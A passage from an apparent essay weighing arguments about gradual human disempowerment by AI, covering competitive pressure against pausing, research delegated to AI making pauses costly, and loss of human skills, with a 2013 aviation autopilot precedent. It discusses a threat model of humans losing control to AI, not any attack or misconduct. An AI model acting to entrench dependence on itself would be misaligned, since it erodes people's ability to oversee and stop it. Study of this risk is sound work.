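The same events also support Kulveit and colleagues' argument. A company that slows down alone may be overtaken, so its head can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still not go first. The pauses followed alarming incidents, but gradual disempowerment might never produce one. If a payments department gets slightly better results each year, for example, nobody has a reason to call for a pause.

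Delegation could also make stopping harder. A company whose researchers still do most of the thinking can switch its models off for two weeks and carry on. If the models did most of the research and fewer people learned to do it, the same pause would disrupt its work much more. Some research already depends on AI. *Who's in Charge?*, which measured how much people rely on AI, used Claude models to rate people's conversations with Claude.

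A harder test of Jedlička's argument would be whether people take a task back from a machine that does it well, just to stay able to do it. Airlines offer a partial precedent. In 2013 America's aviation regulator encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of the autopilot could weaken the skills pilots need in an emergency. But airlines still employed pilots, and the regulator had seen handling errors rise. The payments department would have to keep training officials without such a warning, while its software made fewer mistakes than they did.
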